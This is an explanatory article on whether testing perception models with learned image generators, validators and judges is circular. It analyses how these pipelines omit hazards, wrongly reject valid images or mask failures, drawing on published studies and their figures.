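# Circularity in testing learned perception models with learned generators and learned judges

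## How a learned test pipeline works and where the circularity charge applies

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into a description of a scene that other software can use. A classifier assigns a category to the whole image, a detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmenter labels every pixel. Cars and planetary rovers rely on such models to avoid obstacles, so their makers need to know beforehand where the models fail. Test images traditionally came from collections of photographs. According to *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), they increasingly come from generative models. In some set-ups, other learned models sort the images and grade the answers. This arrangement is suspected of circularity because models that learn from overlapping data may have the same blind spots, and a test built from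 them could then miss the faults it is meant to find.

### A test from prompt to result

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a car's obstacle detector can handle an overturned lorry across a lane. The lorry is a hazard, meaning a condition in the world that can lead the detector into a dangerous error. The engineer types a description of the scene into an image model, the generator, and gets back a batch of pictures. Some show smeared metal or a road that folds into the sky, so a second learned model, the validator, scores each picture and discards those below a threshold. The detector, which is the model under test, processes the rest. For one picture it returns "lane clear". A judge compares this answer with the expected label, "lane blocked", and records a failure. If the judge had recorded a pass instead, the picture would have been stored with thousands of other passes that nobody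 reviews.

Working systems vary this outline. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Its generator alters an existing photograph, and its filters discard alterations that probably change the right answer. The judge is Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model that processes images and text. It first receives the original photograph with its known answer and decides whether that answer still holds for the altered picture. It receives the tested model's output only afterwards, in a separate call. In the main experiment, the judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 suspicious answers as failures, and human annotators agreed with roughly nine in ten of the confirmed failures they sampled.

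*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the lorry example. It started from driving scenes in which a network correctly refrained from accelerating behind a nearby vehicle, and used an image editor to change only that vehicle. The network wrongly accelerated in 10.5% of the pictures when the vehicle was turned into a truck, and in 39.7% when it was turned green. The network was trained only on simulator images, so these rates are weak evidence about cars on real roads, but they show that a pipeline of this kind can find a weakness few people would have thought to look for.

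### The models that fill these roles

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. A tester can change the numbers slightly and decode them into a new image. A VAE rebuilds images unlike its training data poorly, so its reconstruction error can also serve as a validator's score.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images from random numbers while another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. GAN images often look more realistic than a VAE's. But training can end in mode collapse, where the generator covers only a narrow part of the variety in its training data (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*).

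A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its trainers have added to images step by step. It can then produce a new image from pure noise. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion steer this process with an encoded prompt.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text and returns either words or a score for how well the two match. It can therefore screen images, judge answers or be the model under test, and VLTest uses different VLMs for these three jobs. VLMs were still uncommon in automated driving testing when *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) surveyed the field, although several of the surveyed studies already used Stable Diffusion.

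### Scarce photographs and missing labels

Real photographs of overturned lorries are hard to collect because such accidents are rare and each one differs in its position, load, lighting and road. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the safety problem for self-driving cars to this combination of rare events and endlessly variable surroundings, which millions of test miles had not overcome. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) test systems that watch the inside of a car, and early in a design there is no interior to film. They add that existing photographs are a problem too, because public image collections have probably entered the training data of the VLMs under test. A generator can supply test images without waiting for real ones. SeFaR generated pictures of a Martian dust storm, which the available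 rover images lacked, and the rock detector failed on 2.4% of the generated pictures. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint parts of images in search of rare failures of vehicle perception.

Unlike a curated photograph, however, a generated picture has no label that a person has checked. Software testers call the difficulty of knowing the right output for a new input the oracle problem. It is worse for neural networks than for ordinary programs because a network generally has no written specification, only examples of the behaviour its makers want (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*). A network also returns an answer when the input falls outside its task, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car still returns an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning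 Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore define a valid input as one that a person can confidently label using the task's categories. A valid image need not look realistic, since a person can still recognise a dog in a crudely altered picture.

Testers can get an expected label in several ways, and the choice determines where an error can enter. Many take an image with a known label, alter it slightly and assume that the label still applies. This assumption is called label preservation, and Riccio and Tonella found that it sometimes fails. Others take the label from the prompt. If the engineer asked for a blocked lane, the expected label is "lane blocked", which is correct only if the generator drew one. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written rule, such as that the car shall not accelerate when a vehicle is within ten metres, ahead and in the same lane. The rule's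 condition becomes the prompt, and its requirement becomes an arithmetic check that the network's output acceleration is no greater than zero. Recognising a violation therefore requires no learned judge, and the risk lies entirely in whether the image really shows a vehicle that close.

Sorokin and Friedl remove even that risk in part of their work. A rendering engine builds each car interior from a list of settings, so the setting "seat belt: off" is also the expected answer to a question about the belt. For free-form descriptions, which are harder to compare, they score the tested model's text against a template sentence using four similarity measures. Two of these use learned text models, which brings a learned component back into the judging, whereas VLTest has one from the start.

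### Omission, rejection and masking

The circularity charge bundles together three claims, which can be true or false independently of one another.

*Omission* means that a hazard goes untested because the generator does not produce it. If the generator's training images contained almost no overturned lorries, it may produce upright ones even when an engineer prompts it for overturned ones. The test record then shows many passes on lorries, with no sign that overturned ones were never tested.

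*Rejection* means that the validator discards a legitimate picture because it is unlike those it learned from. Published validators often learn from the tested model's own training data, so a picture that is unusual for one, such as a lorry on its side, may be unusual for both. VLTest's filters discarded 9% to 16% of the altered inputs whose original answer was still correct, and 70% to 77% of the rest. Duan and colleagues measured this against their own judge's verdicts, however, so any errors by that judge carry over into the figures. In SeFaR, learned classifiers found the required traffic situation in only 71.4% of the pictures with altered tree density, but when Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples themselves, the situation appeared to be intact. They used the classifiers only to measure quality, but as a filter the classifiers would have discarded good tests.

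*Masking* happens when a real failure is recorded as a pass because the judge makes the same mistake as the model under test. For example, the pale roof of the fallen trailer might look like bright road from behind. If the detector returns "lane clear" and a VLM asked about the same picture agrees, the test passes. This can happen only when the judge interprets the picture itself, so a fixed rule about acceleration cannot mask a failure in this way.

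The three losses also differ in whether a person can find them by checking pictures. Rejected pictures still exist, and a person can look through a sample of them in an afternoon. Masked failures are scattered among the passes, so someone has to relabel passes to find them. An omitted hazard can't be found this way because there is no picture of it.

### What more images can repair

A simple product shows how the losses combine. For one generated image, let *r* be the chance that it renders the hazard, *a* the chance that the validator accepts an image of the hazard, and *j* the chance that the judge recognises a wrong answer on it as wrong. Assume for simplicity that the model under test fails on every such image; if it fails on only some, their share enters as a further factor. The chance that one image leads to a reported failure on the hazard is then

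r × a × j,

and the chance of at least one report from *n* independent images is

1 − (1 − r × a × j)ⁿ.

Suppose one image in a thousand shows an overturned lorry (r = 0.001), the validator discards half of these (a = 0.5), and the judge recognises four wrong answers in five (j = 0.8). The product is 0.0004, so ten thousand images yield four reports on average, with about a 98% chance of at least one. The pipeline works even though every part is mediocre, because images are easy to generate in large numbers. A validator's or a judge's errors alone therefore don't show that the test is useless.

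Generating more images does not help if one of the factors is zero. If the generator never draws the lorry on its side, the validator discards every such picture, or the judge always makes the same mistake as the detector, the product is zero and even ten million images will not reveal the mistake. Very small values are nearly as bad in practice. With *r* at one in a million and the other factors unchanged, ten thousand images give a 0.4% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 7.5 million.

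The word "independent" can also mislead in a less obvious way. A value of 0.8 for *j* may mean that the judge misses a random fifth of the failures on overturned lorries. It may instead express a tester's uncertainty, with an 80% probability that the judge always recognises these failures and a 20% probability that it never does. In the second case, ten thousand images give only about a 79% chance of detecting a failure, and no number of images raises that chance above 80%. More sampling overcomes random misses but not systematic ones, and an average success rate measured over many kinds of picture does not show which kind the judge makes.

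The pipeline also cannot supply its own values for the three factors. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes a similar problem in training. To learn whether synthetic examples improve a model on an under-represented population, a developer needs representative test data from that population, but the lack of such data was the reason for using synthetic examples. In the lorry example, someone has to know independently what an overturned lorry looks like before anyone can measure how often the validator wrongly discards one.

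### Degrees of sharing

The chance of a zero depends on how much the parts have in common. They can share training data, pretrained components, or rules for deciding what counts as a good example. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which examines the use of language models to grade search systems, gives a similar list and adds that such overlap can arise even when the builders and evaluators work separately.

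*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), an interview study, includes a case at one extreme. A practitioner described a team that validated a model's output by that same model's confidence score, and acknowledged that the logic was circular. RBT4DNN falls between the extremes. Mozumder and colleagues fine-tuned Flux, a general text-to-image model, on the training images of the network they wanted to test. They had good reason to do so, because without fine-tuning Flux produced images in which cars drove the wrong way and the camera height changed. Sharing the training images made the generated scenes more realistic, but it also drew the generator towards scenes that the tested network had already learned.

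Other designers try to keep the parts separate. Duan and colleagues chose their image filter so that it would not share a vision encoder with the models under test, and they chose a judge from a family that includes none of those models. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that writes exam questions about time series, also assigns its main roles to different model families. This separation lowers the risk by an unknown amount, since models from different makers can still err on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent.

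A test can still be useful when the generator and the tested model share much of their training data. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) cites earlier work in which images from GANs trained on the tested model's own training set were used to predict its error on a test set. But test-set error is an average over mostly ordinary images, so a model can have a low error while failing on every overturned lorry.

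A test can be incomplete without being circular. Sorokin and Friedl's rendering engine varies only what the engineers listed, such as luggage, posture and light, so a dog on the passenger seat goes untested if nobody listed dogs. VLTest looks for failures only where the tested model departs from the original answer, so it misses cases where an alteration changes the right answer but the model keeps the old one. These gaps may be serious, but they follow from choices that are visible in the design and have no particular connection with the tested model's weaknesses. Circularity requires the test to share the model's blind spots because both learned from the same source.

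## What the generator leaves out

Generators leave out rare scenes partly because their training data contains few of them. If one photograph in 100,000 shows an overturned lorry, a generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would draw one once in every 100,000 unprompted pictures. Real generators tend to draw such scenes even less often, partly because of how developers train the generators and partly because of the settings testers choose when they sample images.

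### How training neglects rare images

*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes two problems that arise when GANs learn from small or unbalanced collections. The output loses variety, or the network overfits and reproduces pictures from its training set. With only five photographs of overturned lorries to learn from, a generator might produce no overturned lorries or reproduce the same five pictures.

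The training objective of a GAN makes this worse. Write G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random numbers z, and D(x) for the probability, according to the second network (the discriminator), that image x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones, so only the second depends on the generator. A smeared lorry raises the second average once the discriminator classifies it as fake, and training corrects the fault. A missing lorry does not raise it, because there is no generated image to score. In theory, training still ends with the generator matching its training data exactly, but De Mitri and colleagues report that in practice it is unstable and prone to mode collapse.

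Diffusion models don't have this defect. Every training image contributes to the denoising error that training reduces, so rare kinds of image count, but only in proportion to their frequency. Suppose upright lorries make up one training image in 100 and overturned lorries one in 100,000, with similar errors on both. Reducing the error on upright lorries by 1% then lowers the average error ten times as much as eliminating the error on overturned ones.

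### Precision, recall and the limits of reweighting

A generator's precision is the share of its images that fall within the range of real ones, so bad images lower it. Its recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of what it produces, so missing images lower it. If a collection of 10,000 lorry photographs includes ten of overturned lorries, a generator that draws flawless upright lorries of every sort, and nothing else, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 99.9%. Both scores are high, even though the missing 0.1% may be what matters most for a safety test.

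Reweighting can correct for scenes that the generator produces too rarely, but not for scenes it never produces. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x on real roads and q(x) its probability under the generator. If each generated image counts with weight p(x)/q(x), the weighted failure rate matches the real one on average, because q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x). If overturned lorries turn up a tenth as often as they should, each one counts ten times. But if q(x) is zero, there is no image to weight. Failures on that scene are then missing from the estimate, and the tester cannot tell this from the estimate itself.

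Reweighting also works poorly when q(x) is very small but not zero. If overturned lorries appear in one in 1,000 real images (p) and one in 100,000 generated images (q), each generated example should get a weight of 100, but a batch of 10,000 generated images will probably contain none.

### People missing from church scenes

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding what a generator omits. The GANs it examines are long obsolete, but how they failed is important for testing.

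They ran 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes through a segmenter that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, and compared the average area of each class in the two sets. In the output of a GAN trained on photographs of churches, people, cars and fences took up fewer pixels than in the photographs. To compare whole models they condensed the differences into one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

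FSD = ‖μg − μt‖² + Tr(Σg + Σt − 2(ΣgΣt)^½)

μ is the vector of mean pixel counts for each class and Σ is the covariance matrix of those counts, for generated (g) and training (t) images. The distance between two random samples of real bedroom photographs was 5.57, by chance alone. For three GANs trained on bedrooms, the distance from the real photographs was 22.6 (StyleGAN), 85.2 (Progressive GAN) and 428.4 (WGAN-GP). Even StyleGAN's images contained too few doors, wardrobes and people.

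A smaller area could mean that the generator left people out, or that it drew them so badly that the segmenter failed to recognise them. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs of people and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. Searching over the random input numbers got stuck because the Progressive GAN had fifteen layers, so they searched over the signals entering its later layers instead. The later layers can draw anything the whole generator can, so if they cannot draw a picture, the whole generator cannot either. The search started from an estimate by a separate network, which they had trained to run the generator backwards layer by layer. On pictures that the GAN itself had produced, this method recovered the original with an accuracy above 99%, so a large mismatch on a real photograph probably reflects a limit of the generator rather than a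 failure of the search.

The churches remained in the reconstructions, but large human figures and fences disappeared. Background filled the space they had occupied, without blur or malformed shapes. A reviewer checking the generated images for visible flaws would have had no reason to reject these. A pedestrian detector tested on them would have missed few pedestrians because the images contained few. The omissions can be detected only by comparing the images with real scenes, and only for classes that the segmenter can label.

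Rarity in the training data does not fully explain what a generator leaves out. The church GAN dropped people but kept fountains, even though people appeared more often in its training photographs. Bau and colleagues left the reason open.

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for four diffusion models. Each model generated pictures from the captions of 10,000 images in LAION-5B, the web collection on which all four had trained. A learned image encoder and a second network then broke the real and generated pictures down into 32,000 visual concepts. In all four models, concepts that appeared too rarely outweighed those that appeared too often, and rarer concepts tended to show larger discrepancies. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas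 of documents.

The models shared some of these gaps. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pattern of over- and under-produced concepts correlated at 0.82 with that of its successor, version 2.1, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Adding a generator from another developer should therefore recover some omitted content, but not all of it, because all four models left out the white areas of documents. The method may also miss gaps involving the rarest concepts. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 images may not capture these concepts, and an overturned lorry might easily be absent from the real set as well.

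### Truncation and guidance

A generator that is able to draw a rare scene may still not do so under the settings that a tester chooses. StyleGAN first converts its random numbers into an intermediate code w, which controls the look of the image. Truncation moves each code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation multiplies each code's distance from the average by ψ. At ψ = 1 the code stays where it is, at ψ = 0.5 it lies half as far from the average, and at ψ = 0 every code equals the average. Codes near the average tend to give clean, typical images. Unusual images come from codes further out, which truncation moves toward the average.

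Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how this affects a test. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each test started from a random seed whose image the classifier labelled correctly. A search then blended in features of a rival class until the classifier's answer changed, and automatic checks rejected images that differed too much from the original. They collected 25 of these images for each dataset and setting. Two annotators, who did not know the setting, decided whether each image still showed its original class. If it did, the changed answer was a genuine fault.

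The table gives their results for digits and photographs. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between pairs of validated images, so a higher number means more variety. The last column for each dataset gives the paper's fault rate, the number of human-validated faults per 100 seeds.

| ψ | Digits: judged valid | Digits: diversity | Digits: faults per 100 seeds | Photos: judged valid | Photos: diversity | Photos: faults per 100 seeds |
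|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.194 | 2.2 | 52% | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 2.3 | 52% | 0.404 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 3.5 | 64% | 0.400 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 2.6 | 60% | 0.406 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 4.4 | 68% | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 3.8 | 64% | 0.338 | 13.5 |

On the photographs, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.5 nearly tripled the number of faults found per seed but reduced the diversity of the images by about a fifth. On the digits, a ψ of 0.6 doubled the faults per seed, with a similar loss of diversity. On clothing, faults per seed showed no steady trend. The validity rate there was already 92% without truncation, and diversity fell from 0.240 to 0.170 at ψ = 0.5. With 25 images per setting, one verdict changes a validity rate by four points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

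A tester who wants to find some faults quickly has good reason to prefer the lower settings. But a higher yield does not mean the test is more thorough, because the fault count covers only the kinds of image that the generator still produces and leaves out any hazard that truncation has removed.

The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. Merabishvili and colleagues also lowered ψ separately for each seed, just far enough to pass the acceptance checks, which relied partly on the tested classifier's own confidence. On digits this produced 15 validated faults from 161 seeds with a diversity of 0.252, higher than at any fixed setting. On photographs it brought almost no gain.

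Diffusion models have a comparable control, the guidance scale ω. At each denoising step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. The sampler then combines the two predictions, in the form given by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*:

ε̂ = ω ε(z, c) + (1 − ω) ε(z, ∅)

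At ω = 1, the second prediction drops out of the formula. Values above 1 amplify the difference the prompt makes, and the usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5. High values generally produce pictures that match the prompt more closely but vary less. For a hazard such as an overturned lorry, strong guidance helps ensure that the lorry appears overturned, but it may also reduce the variety of lorries, roads and positions.

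Merabishvili and colleagues name guidance as a counterpart to truncation but did not test it, so their figures don't apply to diffusion models. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, raises a related worry that methods that steer generated traffic towards danger may collapse onto a narrow set of corner cases.

### Rare objects and rare combinations

With a prompted generator, a tester can measure some omissions by asking for an object and checking whether it appears. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 758 general object names, with 25 images for each and a VLM as checker. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell below an 80% success rate on 21.3% of the objects, and the newer SDXL Turbo did so on 12.0%. SDXL Turbo often failed to draw a recognisable screwdriver.

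Chen and colleagues then added one attribute to objects that the models could draw. By the same 80% criterion, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 84.1% of the combinations they tried and SDXL Turbo on 72.0%. These figures are probably too high, because the VLM agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. If a checker wrongly rejects one correct attribute in seven, a well-drawn combination can easily fall below the 80% threshold.

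Training frequency explains part of the pattern. In a sample of one million items from the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the poorly drawn objects were less common on average, but "badminton" and "sensor" failed despite being fairly common. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion struggles to draw a beaker, even though about 52,000 captions in the training data contain the word. A generator may therefore fail to produce a given hazard even when its training data includes many examples.

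Generators also have difficulty with unusual combinations, a problem *RADIANCE* (2026) describes as the dominance of the familiar. A model may be able to draw dolphins and thorns separately, but a prompt for a thorny dolphin yields an ordinary dolphin, because dolphins in the training data almost never have thorns. An overturned lorry is another such combination, since nearly every photographed lorry stands on its wheels.

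Newer models handle such prompts better. Jiang and colleagues compared generators on RareBench, a set of odd prompts such as a hairy octopus. For objects performing unusual actions, a language model's ratings rose from 44.0 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 76.5 for version 3.5, and human ratings rose from 37.5 to 72.0. Jiang and colleagues then changed the sampling without retraining the model. Their method compares the noise predictions for "a hairy octopus" and "an octopus", amplifies the difference, and uses the outline of an ordinary octopus to preserve the shape. This raised the language model's rating for version 3.5 to 91.0. These are the developers' own measurements on whimsical prompts, but they suggest that a model sometimes fails to draw a combination it is capable of drawing.

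*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) supports that reading. It reports gains on the same benchmark for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and also applies its technique to the video model CogVideoX. Such techniques have limits, and *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) states that its own method may fail when a concept lies far outside what the model has learned. *ADAPT* (2026) describes another approach, which uses a few reference images to select favourable starting noise, so someone must already have photographs of the hazard.

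Older models' failure rates are not good evidence against current ones. On the long English prompts of *UniGenBench++* (2025), FLUX.1-dev scores 69.4 and Google's Nano Banana Pro scores 94.2. But that benchmark measures how well models follow prompts in general, and a model could score very well while drawing every lorry upright.

Evidence for driving video is thinner. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) states that generative models often struggle to produce accidents and extreme weather because real recordings contain so few. NVIDIA responded by training its model further on 20,000 hours of driving footage balanced to include more unusual conditions. For *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA added scenes from a conventional simulator, including encounters with emergency vehicles and pedestrians on unusual paths. Once adapted on only a few clips of a truck hauling trees, *M4World* (2026) could generate that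 truck under varied conditions from descriptions in words and images.

In each case the developers had already identified what was missing. They could not have used a standard test to find it, because the survey of driving world models found no agreed way to measure coverage of rare events.

### What web images can add

A generator with gaps can still cover scenes missing from the training data of the model under test, and the circularity charge depends on that comparison. Bohacek and colleagues put the English part of LAION-5B at 2.3 billion images. If one image in a million shows an overturned lorry, the collection holds about 2,300 of them, while a carmaker's archive of a million frames would, at the same rate, hold one on average. A generator trained on web images could then supply scenes the detector has never encountered, such as the Martian dust storm that Mozumder and colleagues generated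 for a rover's rock detector. The advantage shrinks if the detector also started from a network pretrained on web images.

Prompts extend this advantage to scenes that nobody has photographed. Lorries, fog and level crossings are all familiar, and a generator may be able to combine them even if no training image does. In the product *r* × *a* × *j*, a prompt changes *r* from the hazard's frequency in the training data to the generator's success rate on that prompt, which might raise it from one in a million to one in two. A tester who asks for twenty overturned lorries and receives twenty upright ones can also see that the generator has failed, whereas nothing in the church scenes showed that people were missing.

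This is a strong reply for hazards that someone has thought to name, but it does much less for the others, because a tester has to think of a hazard before prompting for it. Even in a prompted scene, the generator's learned tendencies determine whatever the prompt leaves open. The pictures may show the lorry on its side but never the gravel spilled behind it or the driver climbing out of the cab, unless the tester thinks to request those details too.

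The generator may also get unfamiliar physics wrong. If the lorry was carrying milk, the generator may show a white pool on the asphalt, but its training does not require the liquid to spread as milk would on a sloping road or to reflect headlights correctly. The expected label "lane blocked" would still be right for this picture, and the detector might pass. But it could fail on the real spill, where the reflections look different.

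A generator trained on web photographs may also leave out the effects of a car's camera. Most of those photographs have been processed by a camera, and their owners have usually discarded the spoiled ones. A car's detector receives frames from one particular camera, with its own lens flare, motion distortion and dirt on the glass. Low sun on a wet trailer roof can blind part of that camera's sensor, but a prompt for "glare" will probably produce the attractive kind that photographers keep. Fine-tuning the generator on footage from the car would bring it closer to the real effect, but, as in RBT4DNN, it would also increase the amount of shared training data.

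## Filters for valid images and what they discard

Even when a generator draws an overturned lorry, the image may never reach the results. Many pipelines first run it through a validator, which scores how familiar it looks. Many also use the model under test as a filter, dropping any starting image it gets wrong. Both steps have a sensible purpose, but they can remove the hazard from the test. They determine *a* in the product *r* × *a* × *j*.

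### Two validators based on reconstruction

Dola and colleagues built a validator called DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) because existing test generators produced many images that seemed useless as tests. They train a VAE on the same training set as the classifier under test. Its decoder returns a mean and a variance for each pixel, which they use to calculate how probable the input image is. This reconstruction probability tends to be high for images that resemble the training data.

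To decide how low a score is too low, they needed an anomaly set, which contains images of the same size that show different kinds of things. For a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), they used pictures of clothing, and for one that reads photographed house numbers (SVHN), they used the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They tried many thresholds and kept the one that best separated the anomaly set from the digit or house-number images. It separated them well, with an F-measure (where 1 is perfect) of 0.99 for handwritten digits and 0.94 for house numbers.

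Dola and colleagues deliberately trained the filter on the same data as the classifier. A classifier's accuracy on familiar images doesn't show that it will be accurate on unfamiliar ones, so they treated the range of the training data as the range of inputs the classifier is meant to handle. Ordinary programs have similar limits. A square-root function returns an error for a negative number, and nobody counts that as a fault. But the comparison doesn't hold for a car's detector, which has to deal with an overturned lorry on the road even if the lorry lies outside its training data.

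DAIV classified an average of 42% of the images from three test generators as invalid. Dola and colleagues then replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, and trained it on the same data. One of the generators, DLFuzz, adds faint noise to an image. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits for three of the four classifiers tested, and fewer than 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Whether an image counted as valid therefore depended heavily on the choice of model, and the study did not ask people which model was right.

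The second validator, SelfOracle, began as a monitor for a moving car. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained autoencoders to rebuild camera frames from normal driving. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between a frame x and its rebuilt version x′, taken over all N pixel values:

d(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

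If the individual differences roughly follow a normal distribution, this average roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail. Stocco and colleagues fit such a curve to the errors on normal frames and choose the threshold θ so that

P(d > θ) = ε

where ε is the share of normal frames that the tester is willing to flag by mistake. The curve alone fixes the threshold, so SelfOracle needs no anomaly set.

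Tests of the monitor used 72 simulated drives, with added darkness, rain and snow that were absent from the driving networks' training data. The monitor predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

This result is good for a monitor in the car, where a high reconstruction error indicates that the network may be about to fail. It is worrying for a filter in a test pipeline, which discards images because of that same high error. A tester who generated scenes of heavy rain at night and filtered them with SelfOracle could lose many of the frames most likely to reveal a failure.

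A low ε does not protect rare scenes either. Suppose one of 100,000 training frames shows an overturned lorry, and the tester sets ε at 0.01%. The filter may then reject about ten training frames, and the one with the lorry could easily be among them.

### How the filters compare with people

Riccio and Tonella checked both validators against the judgement of 220 people. They used five generators:

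- DeepXplore changes the brightness of an image or covers parts of it with patches.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- Sinvad alters the short list of numbers from which a generative model makes an image.
- Feature Perturbations alters the signals inside a generative model's first layers.
- DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and bends its lines.

Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for handwritten digits and 100 for house numbers. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, each produced 20, except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to represent such complex pictures. To save computation, every test started from the digit 5 or a pizza. Two crowd workers then chose the class each image showed, or answered that it showed nothing from the task's domain. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed about validity.

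The table gives the counts for the remaining images. The last column shows how many of the valid images still matched their expected label.

| Dataset | Generator | Valid to people | Of these, rejected by DAIV / SelfOracle | Invalid to people | Of these, accepted by DAIV / SelfOracle | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 75 | 65 / 60 | 18 | 18 / 18 | 92% |
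| | DLFuzz | 99 | 59 / 0 | 0 | – | 99% |
| | Sinvad | 96 | 2 / 0 | 0 | – | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 93 | 8 / 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 54% |
| | DeepJanus | 96 | 4 / 0 | 0 | – | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 52 | 31 / 1 | 16 | 6 / 16 | 79% |
| | DLFuzz | 70 | 0 / 0 | 3 | 3 / 3 | 50% |
| | Sinvad | 67 | 0 / 0 | 7 | 7 / 7 | 9% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 61 | 1 / 0 | 14 | 14 / 14 | 46% |
| | DeepJanus | 46 | 46 / 46 | 30 | 0 / 1 | 9% |
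| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 18 | 0 / 0 | 2 | 2 / 2 | 94% |
| | DLFuzz | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 | – | 95% |
| | Sinvad | 6 | 0 / 0 | 4 | 4 / 4 | 83% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 | – | 100% |

On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people found most of the images valid, so a filter that accepted everything would have agreed with them on about 88% by the same averaging. DAIV rejected 256 of the images in the table, but people had found 216 of them valid. SelfOracle rejected 136, and people had found 107 of them valid. These totals depend on the mix of generators, since nearly all the wrong rejections were of images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz or DeepJanus.

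The wrong rejections came from changes that had nothing to do with the digit. Every handwritten digit in the training data has a black background, and DeepXplore often turned the background grey. People ignored this and read the digit, but the VAEs had never learned to rebuild a grey background. DeepJanus turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white shapes, and both validators rejected all 46 that people could still read.

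On ImageNet, both validators made the opposite error, accepting some Sinvad pictures that were patchworks of familiar textures with no recognisable object. They agreed with the human assessors on 60% of Sinvad's images, but that figure rests on only ten pictures, because the assessors disagreed with one another about the other ten. Riccio and Tonella explain that the VAEs had learned so many textures and edges from ImageNet's varied images that they could rebuild almost any picture, including many of the celebrity portraits that served as DAIV's anomaly set. Dola and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing simpler datasets. They knew from earlier work that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher scores to pictures of house numbers, which it has never seen, than to CIFAR-10 images.

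The criticism that validators discard unfamiliar hazards is therefore strongest where the training data is uniform. Driving footage is varied, and a VAE trained on it might well accept an overturned lorry, since the paint, tyres and asphalt would be familiar. It would be more likely to reject a hazard that changes the look of the whole frame, such as thick dust or low sun on a dirty lens.

Neither validator checks whether the expected label is still right. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images preserved their label. Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but in 91% of the valid ones the 5 had become something else, such as a 1. If the classifier then outputs "1", it is correct, but the test records a failure. A filter based on familiarity cannot catch this because a clear 1 is just as familiar as a clear 5.

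### The tested model as a filter

Maryam and colleagues decided against automated validators for these reasons and relied on people instead. Their pipeline still had a filter, which discarded every starting image that the classifier under test did not label as expected.

The researchers compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on each of five tasks, for 15 generators in all. The tasks were handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. They trained each VAE and GAN on the tested classifier's own training set, and fine-tuned the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on images from the same set. Each generator then produced 100 starting images, or seeds.

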